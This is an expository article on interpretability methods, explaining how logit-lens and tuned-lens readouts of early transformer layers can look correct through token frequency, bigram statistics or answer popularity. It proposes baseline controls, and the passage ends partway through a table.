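# Frequency and Popularity Baselines for Early-Layer Answers in Language Models

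## What it means to read an answer from an early layer

Language models such as GPT-2 or Llama compute each prediction in a series of steps called layers. Small models have about a dozen layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Users see only the last layer's output, but researchers who have a model's weights can also decode the unfinished result from an earlier layer into a ranking of words and pieces of words. The top-ranked entry is the early-layer answer.

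Sometimes the early-layer answer is correct and the final output is wrong. Several research groups have read such cases as a sign that the model held the right answer and then lost it. They may be right, but an early layer can also produce the right word for reasons that have little to do with the question, for instance because the word is very common or is the usual answer to questions of that kind. Frequency and popularity baselines measure how often this happens. A baseline is a guess that ignores the question, or the part of it that matters, and that researchers score on the same test items as the early layer.

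Most of the layer-by-layer evidence comes from open models of 20 billion parameters or fewer, because the method needs access to a model's internals. For now, general statements about early layers hold for models of that size.

### From text to a ranked vocabulary

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and over 250,000 in BLOOM, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). Each token enters the model as a vector, called its embedding, which the layers then modify. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms what is already at one position. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so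 at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

The value of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_\ell$, and one step through the model is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for whatever layer $\ell$ adds. In a question-answering test the position of interest is the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from there.

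After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$ (many papers call it the unembedding matrix). The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "Berlin". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. "Paris" has rank 1, which makes it the top-1 token, and "Rome" has rank 2. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct token has rank 1.

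All of this concerns a single token, but many answers are longer. An early-layer answer of "New" could start New York or New Delhi. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) took questions that eight open models had failed and edited the final hidden state to favor the correct first token. The models then produced that token in 83–93% of cases, but the full answer was correct in only 31–38%.

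### The logit lens

The logit lens runs the model's last step early. It takes the hidden state from an intermediate layer, applies the final normalisation and the output matrix, and needs no training:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

A softmax over the result gives a probability distribution for that layer. The method goes back to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who applied it to the layers of GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues summarise the post as finding that the distributions converge more or less steadily on the final answer.

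Decoding an early layer can work because the residual stream is additive. The final hidden state equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add, and the logit lens gives the output the model would produce if those additions were zero. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that presents such methods to non-experts, describes this output as the prediction the model would choose if it had to commit at that layer. An ordinary run doesn't require a prediction there. A researcher obtains the early-layer answer by applying a decoder, and a different decoder may give a different answer.

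The main alternative is the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues, which applies a learned affine map for each layer before the same decoding:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The choice of lens changes the early-layer scores a good deal. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens of text in a twelve-layer model, scoring each layer by how often its top-1 token is the actual next token.

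| Layer | Logit lens, top-1 accuracy | Tuned lens, top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 7th | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 10th | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12th (final) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

At the first layer, the same hidden states look three times as accurate under one decoder as under the other. The decoded answers are also right 9% of the time after a single layer, when the model has done very little with the context. Some of these early successes are easy to explain. In the same model, the top prediction after "Abraham" settles on "Lincoln" at the first layer. On a prompt about the speed of light, the correct token, "second", becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

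### The inference and its rival

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. The logit lens gives "Paris" at a middle layer, but the final output is "Lyon". This does not necessarily mean that the model had retrieved the correct answer and later layers overwrote it.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) conjecture in *Overthinking the Truth* that when a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, "the model *knows* the right answer, but imitates and *says* the wrong answer". They found that decoding from an earlier layer beat the full model on these prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for counting the characters in a word, where a few components near the end of the model are said to "override otherwise correct intermediate representations". If this interpretation is right, researchers could recover correct answers that the model fails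 to output.

If the same layer also decodes to "Paris" for prompts about the capitals of Italy, Japan and Kenya, then its correct answer for France did not depend on the country in the prompt.

An example with invented numbers shows how an early layer that always gives the same answer can appear to know facts. A test has 100 prompts about capital cities, 12 of them about France in various wordings. The final layer gets 80 right, and 3 of its 20 errors are on the France prompts. The early layer decodes to "Paris" on all 100 prompts, so it is right on 12. A researcher who checks only the final layer's 20 errors for correct early-layer answers finds 3, or 15%, and each looks like a fact that the model knew and then overwrote. Those 3 cases alone can't show whether the model knew the answer or the early layer produces "Paris" regardless of the question. The evidence that distinguishes these explanations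 is in the 88 prompts about other countries, where the early layer also decodes to "Paris".

### Four ways to be right by luck

Answering "Paris" to every prompt is an extreme case of one kind of lucky guess. There are at least four kinds, and they differ in how much of the prompt the guess depends on.

An early-layer guess can simply be a common token, whatever the prompt. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top-ranked predictions in early layers are mostly high-frequency tokens, and they call these predictions statistical guesses. Such guesses are right fairly often on ordinary text, since the ten most frequent tokens make up roughly a quarter of English Wikipedia, but they are almost never right when the answer is a person's name. Common tokens are therefore mainly a concern when the test uses running text, or when the correct answers are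 ordinary words or digits.

Other guesses depend only on the last token of the prompt. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can only embed the current token and decode it. At best, it can reproduce how often one token follows another, so that "Barack" leads to "Obama". Every larger transformer contains the same direct path from embedding to output, and *Bigram Subnetworks* finds that the parameters sufficient for these word-pair predictions are concentrated in the first MLP layer. Such predictions can be misleading in a factual test. With the prompt "The capital of France is", the last token is "is" whichever country is named, so the guess never changes. If the prompt is reworded to end in "France", the guess may well become "Paris", and other countries may bring up their own best-known cities. The early-layer answer then varies between questions and is often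 right, but it doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. It would probably also be "Paris" if the prompt asked for the city with the most museums in France.

A popular answer depends on a little more of the prompt, because the guess reflects the type of question (a capital city, a place of birth) but not whom or what the question is about. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, showed this effect in BERT-large, an older model that fills in blanks. Its precision was 30.4% on LAMA, a standard set of factual queries in which a few answers recur very often, and 16.5% on a comparable set in which each answer to a given type of query occurs equally often. When the researchers also blanked out the subject, so that the query amounted to "somebody was born in ...", the distribution of predictions stayed strongly correlated with the one for the full queries in more than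 half of the query types. The figures do not carry over to early layers, because they come from the final outputs of a different kind of model, but the mechanism is the same as in the Paris example.

When a task has a fixed set of options, early layers can also favour particular labels. On a sentiment task, Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" up to the last layer, and on multiple-choice questions its middle layers leaned somewhat towards option A. A layer that always favours "positive" scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. It is also right on every positive review that the final layer gets wrong, so a search for overwritten answers would count all of those reviews.

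### Why a correct guess is not evidence of knowledge

A lucky answer is still correct and should count toward accuracy, but it cannot support a claim about latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information in the model that identifies the correct answer to this particular question, whether or not the model outputs that answer.

The difference can be put in terms of odds. Let $K$ be the hypothesis that the hidden state contains information identifying France's capital. Observing "Paris" multiplies the odds on $K$ by

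$$\frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid K)}{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{not } K)}$$

If a layer decodes to "Paris" whatever the country, it gives that answer with probability 1 whether or not the information is there, so the ratio is 1 and the observation changes nothing. If the layer always gives "Paris" when the information is there, but also gives it for 40% of other countries, the ratio is 2.5, which raises a prior probability of 20% to about 38%. If it gives "Paris" for only 1% of other countries, the ratio is 100 and the same prior rises to 96%. The layer produces the same correct token in all three cases, but the token's value as evidence depends on how often the layer gives "Paris" for other countries. That rate only approximates how often the layer would answer "Paris" for France without the information, since the word "France" may make "Paris" more likely by association alone.

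A ratio of 1 also gives no reason to think that the model lacks the fact, since the model may produce it easily when the prompt is worded differently.

Philosophers disagree about what knowledge is, but they tend to agree that a lucky guess doesn't count. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reviews five standard definitions. A guess fails one because it is not a belief, another because nothing justifies it, and a third because it is true only by accident. Language-model research has often used a looser standard, under which a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". By that standard, a layer that decodes to "Berlin" for every country would know the capital of Germany. Fierro and colleagues consider it a step in the right direction when researchers discard facts that a model still gets right without the critical part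 of the input.

*PatchLens* warns that a top-ranked token at one layer may not survive to the output, and that the logit lens shows what information is present in a hidden state, not what the model uses. This slightly overstates what the lens shows, because a top-ranked "Paris" shows only that the state favours "Paris", not that it contains information about France.

Ruscio and Thompson make the most careful recent version of the claim. They took questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities, and selected those where the final layer of a model did not rank the correct first token highest. They did this for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then checked whether the correct token outscored up to eight wrong answers, drawn from questions of the same type, in the middle and later layers. It did so in 23–42% of the failures under the logit lens, and in 27–31%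 under a probe trained to pick out correct answers. The same probe trained on randomised labels gave 10–15%, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight competitors. The correct token outscored the wrong answers under all three of the logit lens, a tuned reader and the trained probe in only 10–16% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore claim only that a specified reader can decode the answer, and make no claim about whether the model believes or knows it.

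The eight same-type competitors are a good control for a layer that encodes only the type of answer. They are a weaker control for a layer that favours "Paris" on every question, because that layer would rank "Paris" above all eight whenever it is the correct answer. Randomised labels may not fix this weakness, because a probe trained on them has little chance to learn which answers are common.

A full test therefore needs several checks, done in order. The tester first checks the readout, since a lens that favours common words will distort every later figure. Next, the tester measures the baselines for token frequency and word pairs, then label priors where the task has fixed options, and answer popularity where it asks for facts. The excess accuracy is the early layer's accuracy minus that of the strongest relevant baseline on the same questions. In the Paris example both figures are 12%,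 so the excess is zero. If the excess is above zero, the tester changes the question to see whether the early-layer answer changes with it. The tester then settles which layers and cases to count, because this choice can inflate an otherwise sound result. With those rules set, the tester can return to the published cases.

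## Why early layers seem to predict common words

Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens to decode four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) and concluded that early layers make statistical guesses. The common tokens decoded from those layers may come from the models, but they could also come from the lens, because a tuned lens learns during training which tokens the model predicts most often.

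### How common the early tokens are

Gupta and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia and sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups.

| Tokens, by frequency rank | Share of Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 23–25% |
| 11–100 | 16–20% |
| 101–1,000 | 16–21% |
| All others (tens of thousands) | 35–40% |

They then gave the models Wikipedia paragraphs cut off at random points and recorded which token the tuned lens ranked first at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at layer 1, but only about a third of the final predictions. In Llama3-8B, the shares were about 57% and 30%. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent rose from about 10% of the early top predictions to roughly 40% of the final ones.

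When layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B decoded to one of the ten most frequent tokens, the model's final prediction was a different token almost 80% of the time. When it decoded to a token outside the thousand most frequent, the final prediction differed nearly every time.

The 20% of layer-1 predictions that survived suggest that layer 1 already uses something in the prompt, most likely its last token. A fixed guess that ignores the prompt can match the final prediction only as often as the final layer predicts that token. To survive 20% of the time, the guessed token would have to make up a fifth of all final predictions. That is unlikely, because the ten most frequent tokens together make up about a third of Pythia's final predictions, or 3.3% each on average.

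Gupta and colleagues also looked at which kinds of words appear early. For each prompt, they took the model's final prediction, such as the noun "day" after "Today is a sunny", and found the first layer at which the tuned lens ranked it highest. They used 100,000 prompts for each part of speech. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" and "a" first reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives close to layer 20.

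Common words may reach rank 1 in earlier layers because the model works out easy words first, or because early layers favor frequent tokens whatever the prompt. If an early layer decoded to "the" on every prompt, the measure would record an early success whenever the final prediction was "the", even though the layer had not distinguished those prompts from any others. The measure also counts only the first time a token reaches rank 1, and the token may lose that rank a layer later. Gupta and colleagues accept that token frequency could explain the ordering, and they use factual questions to separate the two explanations.

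### What a tuned lens learns from an uninformative layer

Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens's map, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, so that the lens's output comes as close as possible to the model's final output. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a final distribution $p$ and a lens distribution $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

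The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. If the final layer is certain of "day" and the lens gives "day" 25%, the divergence is $\log_2(1/0.25)$, or 2 bits. Training minimises the average divergence over many prompts $x$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)\big]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution rather than the actual next token, so training doesn't push it to learn anything the model doesn't output. Belrose and colleagues start each map as the identity, which makes an untrained tuned lens the same as a logit lens. They train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens.

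Now suppose that a layer's hidden state carries no information about the prompt. The lens then has to give the same distribution $q$ every time. Write $\bar p$ for the marginal distribution, which is the average probability each token receives from the final layer over all prompts. Splitting $\log(p_x/q)$ into $\log(p_x/\bar p) + \log(\bar p/q)$ and averaging over prompts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x\,\|\,\bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

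The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, so the lens can't change it. The second term is zero when $q = \bar p$. With no information, the best constant output is therefore the marginal distribution of the model's final predictions.

A tuned lens can get close to this output by setting $A_\ell$ to zero and using $b_\ell$ alone. The match is only approximate because $b_\ell$ has at most a few thousand numbers to set the probabilities of 50,000 or more tokens.

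On ordinary text, the marginal distribution favours common words. A tuned lens on an uninformative layer would therefore decode to "the", or whichever token has the highest average probability, on every prompt. That answer would come from the lens's training rather than the hidden state. Real early layers carry some information, at least about the current token, but the less information they carry about the next token, the closer the best lens output is to the marginal distribution.

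### Equal average probability, unequal top ranks

An early layer can seem to predict "the" even when the lens does not exaggerate that word's probability. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, the final layer correctly gives "the" a probability of 100% on 50 prompts and 0% on the other 950, for an average of 5%. A tuned lens on an uninformative layer gives "the" 5% on every prompt. If no other token averages more than 4%, "the" is the lens's top prediction on all 1,000 prompts.

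| | Final layer | Tuned lens on an uninformative layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "the" | 5% | 5% |
| Prompts with "the" at rank 1 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Prompts where a top-ranked "the" is correct | 50 | 50 |
| Accuracy when "the" ranks first | 100% | 5% |

On average, the early-layer lens and the final layer give "the" the same probability. But "the" ranks first twenty times as often under the lens, because 5% is enough for the top rank when every other token has less. A researcher who tracked the top predictions through the layers would find that 95% of them change by the end, and might describe this as heavy refinement of an early guess.

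If layer 1 carried no information, the same common token would rank first on every prompt, and the ten most frequent tokens would make up 100% of top predictions. The observed shares are lower, at 75% in Pythia-6.9B and 57% in Llama3-8B, as one would expect if the layer carries a little information and the lens fills in the rest from averages.

### The logit lens gives the opposite picture

The logit lens has no trained part that could learn token frequencies. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to the same kind of early hidden states, the most frequent tokens were a minority of the top predictions, and tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated.

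A lens that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would choose one outside the thousand most common 98% of the time, so this result doesn't mean that early layers favour rare words. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the large share of tokens outside the top thousand and to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers, and that explanation seems right.

Belrose and colleagues had already measured how far the logit lens departs from the final layer's averages. They call a lens unbiased if it gives every token the same average probability as the final layer does. They measure bias at layer $\ell$ as the divergence $D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell)$, where $\bar p$ is the average output of the final layer and $\bar q_\ell$ is the average output of the lens. For the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the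 lens gives tokens about one sixteenth of the average probability the final layer gives them, and 5 bits means one thirty-second (as a geometric average, weighted by the final layer's average probabilities). The bias between the final outputs of two different models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, was only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had a much lower bias than the logit lens.

The logit lens also makes different errors in different models. Belrose and colleagues found that at more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the current input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation. In their GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. It works better on GPT-2, but even there, nostalgebraist reports in the original post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), that some of the very early layers decode to guesses one would make without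 context and just as many decode to nonsense such as "Garland".

Token frequency also affects the logit lens to some extent. In GPT-2, the decoding step adds the same fixed set of logits to every hidden state. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), a forum post by a self-described beginner, reports a correlation of 0.656 between these fixed logits and the logarithm of token frequency. In the post's test on 60 prompts, the logit lens at the earliest layer of GPT-2 small gave the model's eventual prediction a median rank of 43 with the fixed logits and 910 without them. The experiment was small and informal, but it illustrates the general problem that part of an apparently good early prediction can come from the decoding step, which the lens reuses, rather than from the early layer.

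### Two checks on the tuned lens

Gupta and colleagues tested in two ways whether the common tokens came from the tuned lens.

They first averaged each vocabulary token's probability over many prompts, using the tuned lens at four intermediate layers of Pythia-6.9B, and compared these averages with the final layer's. The tuned lens averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in the early layers. They concluded that the tuned lens does not put extra probability on frequent tokens.

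That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't explain where the frequency comes from. The training loss would produce the same match on a layer with no information at all, because the best constant output is the marginal distribution. If a probe has a freely adjustable constant for every token, minimising this loss makes its average predictions equal the average targets, however informative its inputs are. The tuned lens has less freedom than that, but training still moves its average predictions towards the average targets. A match in average probability therefore shows that the training worked, and the example with 1,000 prompts shows that the top-ranked tokens can be heavily skewed even when the averages match.

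Gupta and colleagues also argue that an artefact of training should appear at every layer, since they train the lens for each layer with the same loss, whereas common tokens dominate only the early layers. But the same loss has different effects on different layers. The hidden state often identifies the next token at a late layer, which lets the lens do much better than the marginal distribution, but early layers often lack that information. A lens that predicts close to the marginal distribution when it lacks information would also produce common tokens mainly in the early layers.

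Their other, more demanding check tested whether a tuned lens learns to translate frequent tokens well and neglects the rest, which could happen because KL divergence gives more weight to frequent tokens. The researchers retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text, so the cut reduced its influence to that of a token with a frequency of about 0.005%, below the average of about 0.02% for tokens ranked 101 to 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers, as it had been with the original lens.

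How much this shows depends on how they made the cut, and the paper's appendix does not fully specify it. The description fits best with a lower weight $w_v$ on the term for "the" inside the KL sum. In that case the best constant output changes to

$$q(v) = \frac{w_v\,\bar p(v)}{\sum_u w_u\,\bar p(u)}$$

With a weight of 0.001, the constant probability of "the" falls from 5% to about 0.005%. A lens with a free constant for each token would then almost never decode an uninformative layer to "the". If early layers still decoded to "the", that would be evidence against the idea that the trained constant alone produces this answer.

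The researchers may instead have left out most of the prompts on which "the" was the next token. That would be a much weaker test, because the final layer also gives "the" some probability on other prompts. Suppose it gives "the" 62% on 50 prompts and 2% on the other 950, which averages 5%. Without the 50 prompts, the average falls to 2%, and "the" could easily still rank among the top tokens in a constant output.

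Even the stronger version would not show that the hidden state contains the preference for "the". The lens can't adjust each token separately, so training that raises the scores of "a", "its" and "this" is likely to raise the score of "the" too, if the output matrix represents these words similarly. The model's output step may also favour common tokens by itself, as it appears to do in GPT-2. The retrained lens is evidence that the result does not come from giving too much weight to "the" during training, but it does not show how much of the preference is in the early hidden state and how much is in the rest of the decoder.

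### Does the model propose a guess?

Gupta and colleagues argue that a common token is the best available guess when a layer has little context, and that optimisation during pretraining leads models to guess this way.

However, pretraining scores only the model's final output, so it doesn't reward layer 1 for a hidden state that decodes to "the" or penalise it for one that decodes to nonsense. The loss used to train the tuned lens does reward a good guess at layer 1. The argument about the best available guess is therefore sound, but it explains the lens's behaviour better than the model's.

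The vectors that later layers add to the residual stream are not zero on average, and a model may rely on that average. The logit lens leaves these vectors out, so Belrose and colleagues introduce $b_\ell$ as a constant replacement for them. When the tuned lens decodes layer 1 to "the", some of the preference for "the" may therefore come from the average contribution of all the layers after layer 1.

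Some evidence for early predictions comes from the model itself. Belrose and colleagues tested whether each layer of Pythia-6.9B moves the hidden state in a direction that reduces the model's prediction error. Every layer did so at least 95% of the time, although the alignment was weak (the absolute cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05). This is consistent with layers gradually improving a prediction, in which case an early layer could hold a rough version of it.

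They also ran causal tests. In one, they erased the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the tuned lens and measured the effect on the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the directions with more influence on the lens also had more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens picks up features the model uses. But the researchers erased a direction by replacing its value with the average over many inputs, which leaves any constant part of the hidden state in place. The test therefore covers features that differ between prompts, not a default preference for "the", which is by definition the same for every prompt. In a related test on Pythia-160M, changes in the lens's output matched changes in the model's output less well at earlier layers, where the common tokens appear.

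*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer readout that is not trained on the model's outputs. It measures how small changes to a layer's hidden state affect the final hidden states at the same and later positions, averages this effect over a thousand prompts, and uses the average in place of the remaining layers. It has no fitted constant that could absorb token frequencies. In the paper's example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. If early layers strongly promoted common tokens, one might expect some sign of it there. This is weak evidence against the idea, though, because the Jacobian lens identifies words the model might produce at any later point, not specifically the next token.

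A more direct test would train a tuned lens on shuffled data, pairing each prompt's final distribution with the layer-1 hidden state of a different prompt. This lens could learn little besides the marginal distribution. If it put the ten most frequent tokens first on nearly every prompt, the lens alone could explain their dominance at layer 1. Their lower share under the ordinary lens would then reflect information in the hidden states. Showing that the model uses an early preference for common tokens would also require removing that preference from the hidden state and finding that the final output changes.

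Until someone has done this, the safest claim is that a lens trained to predict the model's final output mostly predicts common tokens from early layers.

### Choosing a lens and reporting both

For early layers, the tuned lens is usually the better main readout. It is much less biased than the logit lens, and it works on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo where the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues trained a full set of lenses for one model in under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors, and they have released ready-made lenses for widely used models. A lens for a base model also works reasonably well on fine-tuned versions. On Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA-13B, the LLaMA-13B lens increased the divergence from the final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text, compared with a lens trained for Vicuna-13B.

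The text used to train a tuned lens determines its default answer. With general text, the default is a common token such as "the", which is almost never the right answer to a factual question. With questions about capital cities, the default is the capital that the model predicts most often. If that capital is "Paris", an uninformative layer would behave exactly like the early layer in the earlier capital-city example. Training the lens on general text is safer for factual tests, but testers should report which text they used in either case.

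The tester can estimate the default by averaging a layer's hidden states over many prompts and decoding the average. It also helps to count how many different tokens rank first across the whole test. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* shows why this count is useful. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. With only the largest 1% of its weights kept, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11. But only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, and the top predictions were all filler such as commas and spaces. The altered lens scored better because it ranked common tokens highly on every prompt.

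The logit lens is still useful as a second readout because it has no trained part and fails in different ways from a trained lens. Reporting results from both lenses on the same questions helps locate the source of a correct early-layer answer.

| Tuned lens | Logit lens | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The trained map is not needed to explain the answer. Compare it with the frequency and popularity baselines. |
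| Correct | Wrong | See whether the answer is the tuned lens's default. If not, the layer may represent it in a form that the logit lens can't decode. |
| Wrong | Correct | See whether the answer is the current input token, and how often the logit lens gives it on other prompts. |

Agreement between the two methods is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both use the model's final normalisation and output matrix. A bias towards common tokens in that last step would affect both.

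## Measuring what token frequency and word pairs explain

With either lens, some of the correct answers from an early layer will be ones that could have been guessed from word counts alone. The tester can find out how many by scoring such guesses on the same questions. The table lists five baselines for token frequency and word pairs, roughly from weakest to strongest, although the order can vary with the prompts.

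| Baseline | What the guess depends on | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram, whole vocabulary | Nothing in the prompt | Count every token in a large corpus and always guess the most frequent one |
| Constant lens | Nothing in the prompt | Train a tuned lens that has only its constant term |
| Unigram, plausible answers only | The type of question | Use the same counts, but guess the most frequent token among the possible answers |
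| Bigram | The last prompt token | Count which tokens follow that token in the corpus and guess the most frequent |
| Embedding lens | The last prompt token and, in some models, its position | Train a tuned lens on the hidden state before the first layer |

### Counting tokens and pairs

The whole-vocabulary unigram baseline always predicts the same token, usually "the" or a comma. That prediction is correct for a few percent of tokens in running text and for almost no factual questions, so beating the baseline on a factual test shows little about an early layer.

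The restricted version is harder to beat. For questions about capital cities, the tester lists the first token of every capital and always guesses the one that is most frequent in the corpus. If that token is "London" and 7% of the questions are about the United Kingdom, the baseline scores 7%. It can never score higher than the majority-answer baseline, which uses the fixed guess that matches the most correct answers. The tester should also take the early layer's highest-ranked token from the same list as its answer, because otherwise only the baseline benefits from being limited to capitals.

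For the bigram baseline, let $c(u)$ be the number of times token $u$ occurs in the corpus and $c(u,v)$ the number of times $v$ comes directly after it. The estimated probability of $v$ after $u$ is

$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{c(u,v)}{c(u)}$$

Many reasonable pairs never occur even in a large corpus, and this formula gives them a probability of zero. A common remedy is to mix in some of the unigram probability, for example 90% of the bigram estimate and 10% of the unigram estimate.

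The bigram baseline is weak when every prompt ends the same way, such as in "is" or in the fixed marker that usually opens a chat model's turn, because its guess never changes. An early layer can then beat it easily, but this doesn't show whether the name of the country leads the model to the capital by association.

### What a model can predict from one token

Elhage and colleagues' transformer with no layers explains why the last token is such a useful predictor. The model multiplies the token's embedding by the output matrix, so its logits are the entries of $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. Nothing moves information between positions, and the model has to give the same distribution $q_u$ in every context that ends in token $u$. Its average loss on those contexts is

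$$-\sum_v P(v \mid u)\,\log q_u(v)$$

which is lowest when $q_u(v) = P(v \mid u)$. The best such a model can do is therefore to reproduce the bigram table. It can only approximate the table, because GPT-2 small, for example, has vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The two matrices together hold at most 77 million numbers, and the table has 2.5 billion entries.

In deeper models, this term is the direct path from embedding to output. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the output logits are

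$$W_U h_{\text{final}} = W_U h_0 + \sum_\ell W_U F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. The first term on the right is the zero-layer model. It no longer has to match the bigram table, since other parts of the network also predict word pairs. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a kind of residual, which often covers pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict.

For this reason, the logit lens applied to the embedding is a poor bigram baseline. *Bigram Subnetworks* measured how poor it is using surprisal, the negative log probability that a predictor gives to the actual next token. Two predictors' surprisals correlate strongly if they give low probability to the same tokens. The table gives the correlation with a bigram model for three predictors.

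| Model | Embedding decoded directly | Embedding with a fitted linear map | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.305 | 0.615 | 0.690 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.628 | 0.936 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.921 | 0.680 |

In two of the three models, a linear map recovers bigram predictions almost completely from the hidden state before the first layer. A tuned lens is such a map, so *Bigram Subnetworks* warns that it may be too strong a probe and may find "intermediate predictions" that the model never makes. The paper considers the logit lens too weak because it misses many predictions in early layers.

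The embedding lens uses this weakness of the tuned lens as a control. The tester trains a tuned lens on $h_0$ with the same text and settings as the lens for a later layer, such as layer 8. At best, this lens gives, for each last token, the average of the model's final predictions over all contexts ending in that token, so any correct answer it gives depends only on the last token. The meaning of "layer 0" varies. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), a study of how layerwise predictions relate to human reading times, uses it for the embedding output, but some software uses it for the output of the first layer.

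An embedding lens can underestimate what the last token explains. In Pythia-160M, the fitted map reached 0.615, while a small part of the model's own layers, isolated by *Bigram Subnetworks*, reached 0.953 with 8.5% of the non-embedding parameters. Much of that part is in the first MLP, which the embedding lens leaves out. A stricter control is to run the model on the last prompt token alone, after the usual start-of-text marker, and decode layer 8 of that run. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), a paper on breaking hidden states into interpretable features, suggests that this control matters at every depth. At every layer, the hidden state at the end of a prompt was closer to the state for its last token alone (or a nearly identical token) than to the state for any other single token more than 20% of the time. This was true even for Gemma 2B, where a random match among 256,000 tokens would be extremely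 rare. However, a nearby hidden state does not guarantee the same decoded answer.

The constant lens is a simpler version in which the tester sets $A_\ell$ to zero and trains only $b_\ell$. Its output approximates the marginal distribution of the model's final outputs. Because it ignores the hidden state, one constant lens serves for all layers. Its advantage over corpus counts is that it includes the model's own preferences for particular tokens. Reusing $b_\ell$ from a trained tuned lens isn't enough, because the average of $A_\ell h_\ell$ also contributes to that lens's default answer.

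None of the five baselines covers associations with earlier words. Elhage and colleagues show that a single attention layer is enough to produce skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token changes the prediction for the token after the current one. For example, "France" appearing a few words before "is" could make "Paris" more likely whatever the prompt asks. Finding such cases requires changing the question in the prompt.

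### Excess accuracy and the gain in bits

As a formula, the excess accuracy of layer $\ell$ over the relevant baselines $b$ is

$$\text{Excess}_\ell = \text{Acc}_\ell - \max_b \text{Acc}_b$$

Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions about capitals, and some of the questions end with the name of the country. All readouts choose from the same list of capitals. The numbers in this example are invented.

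| Readout | Correct | Average log₂ probability of the correct answer |
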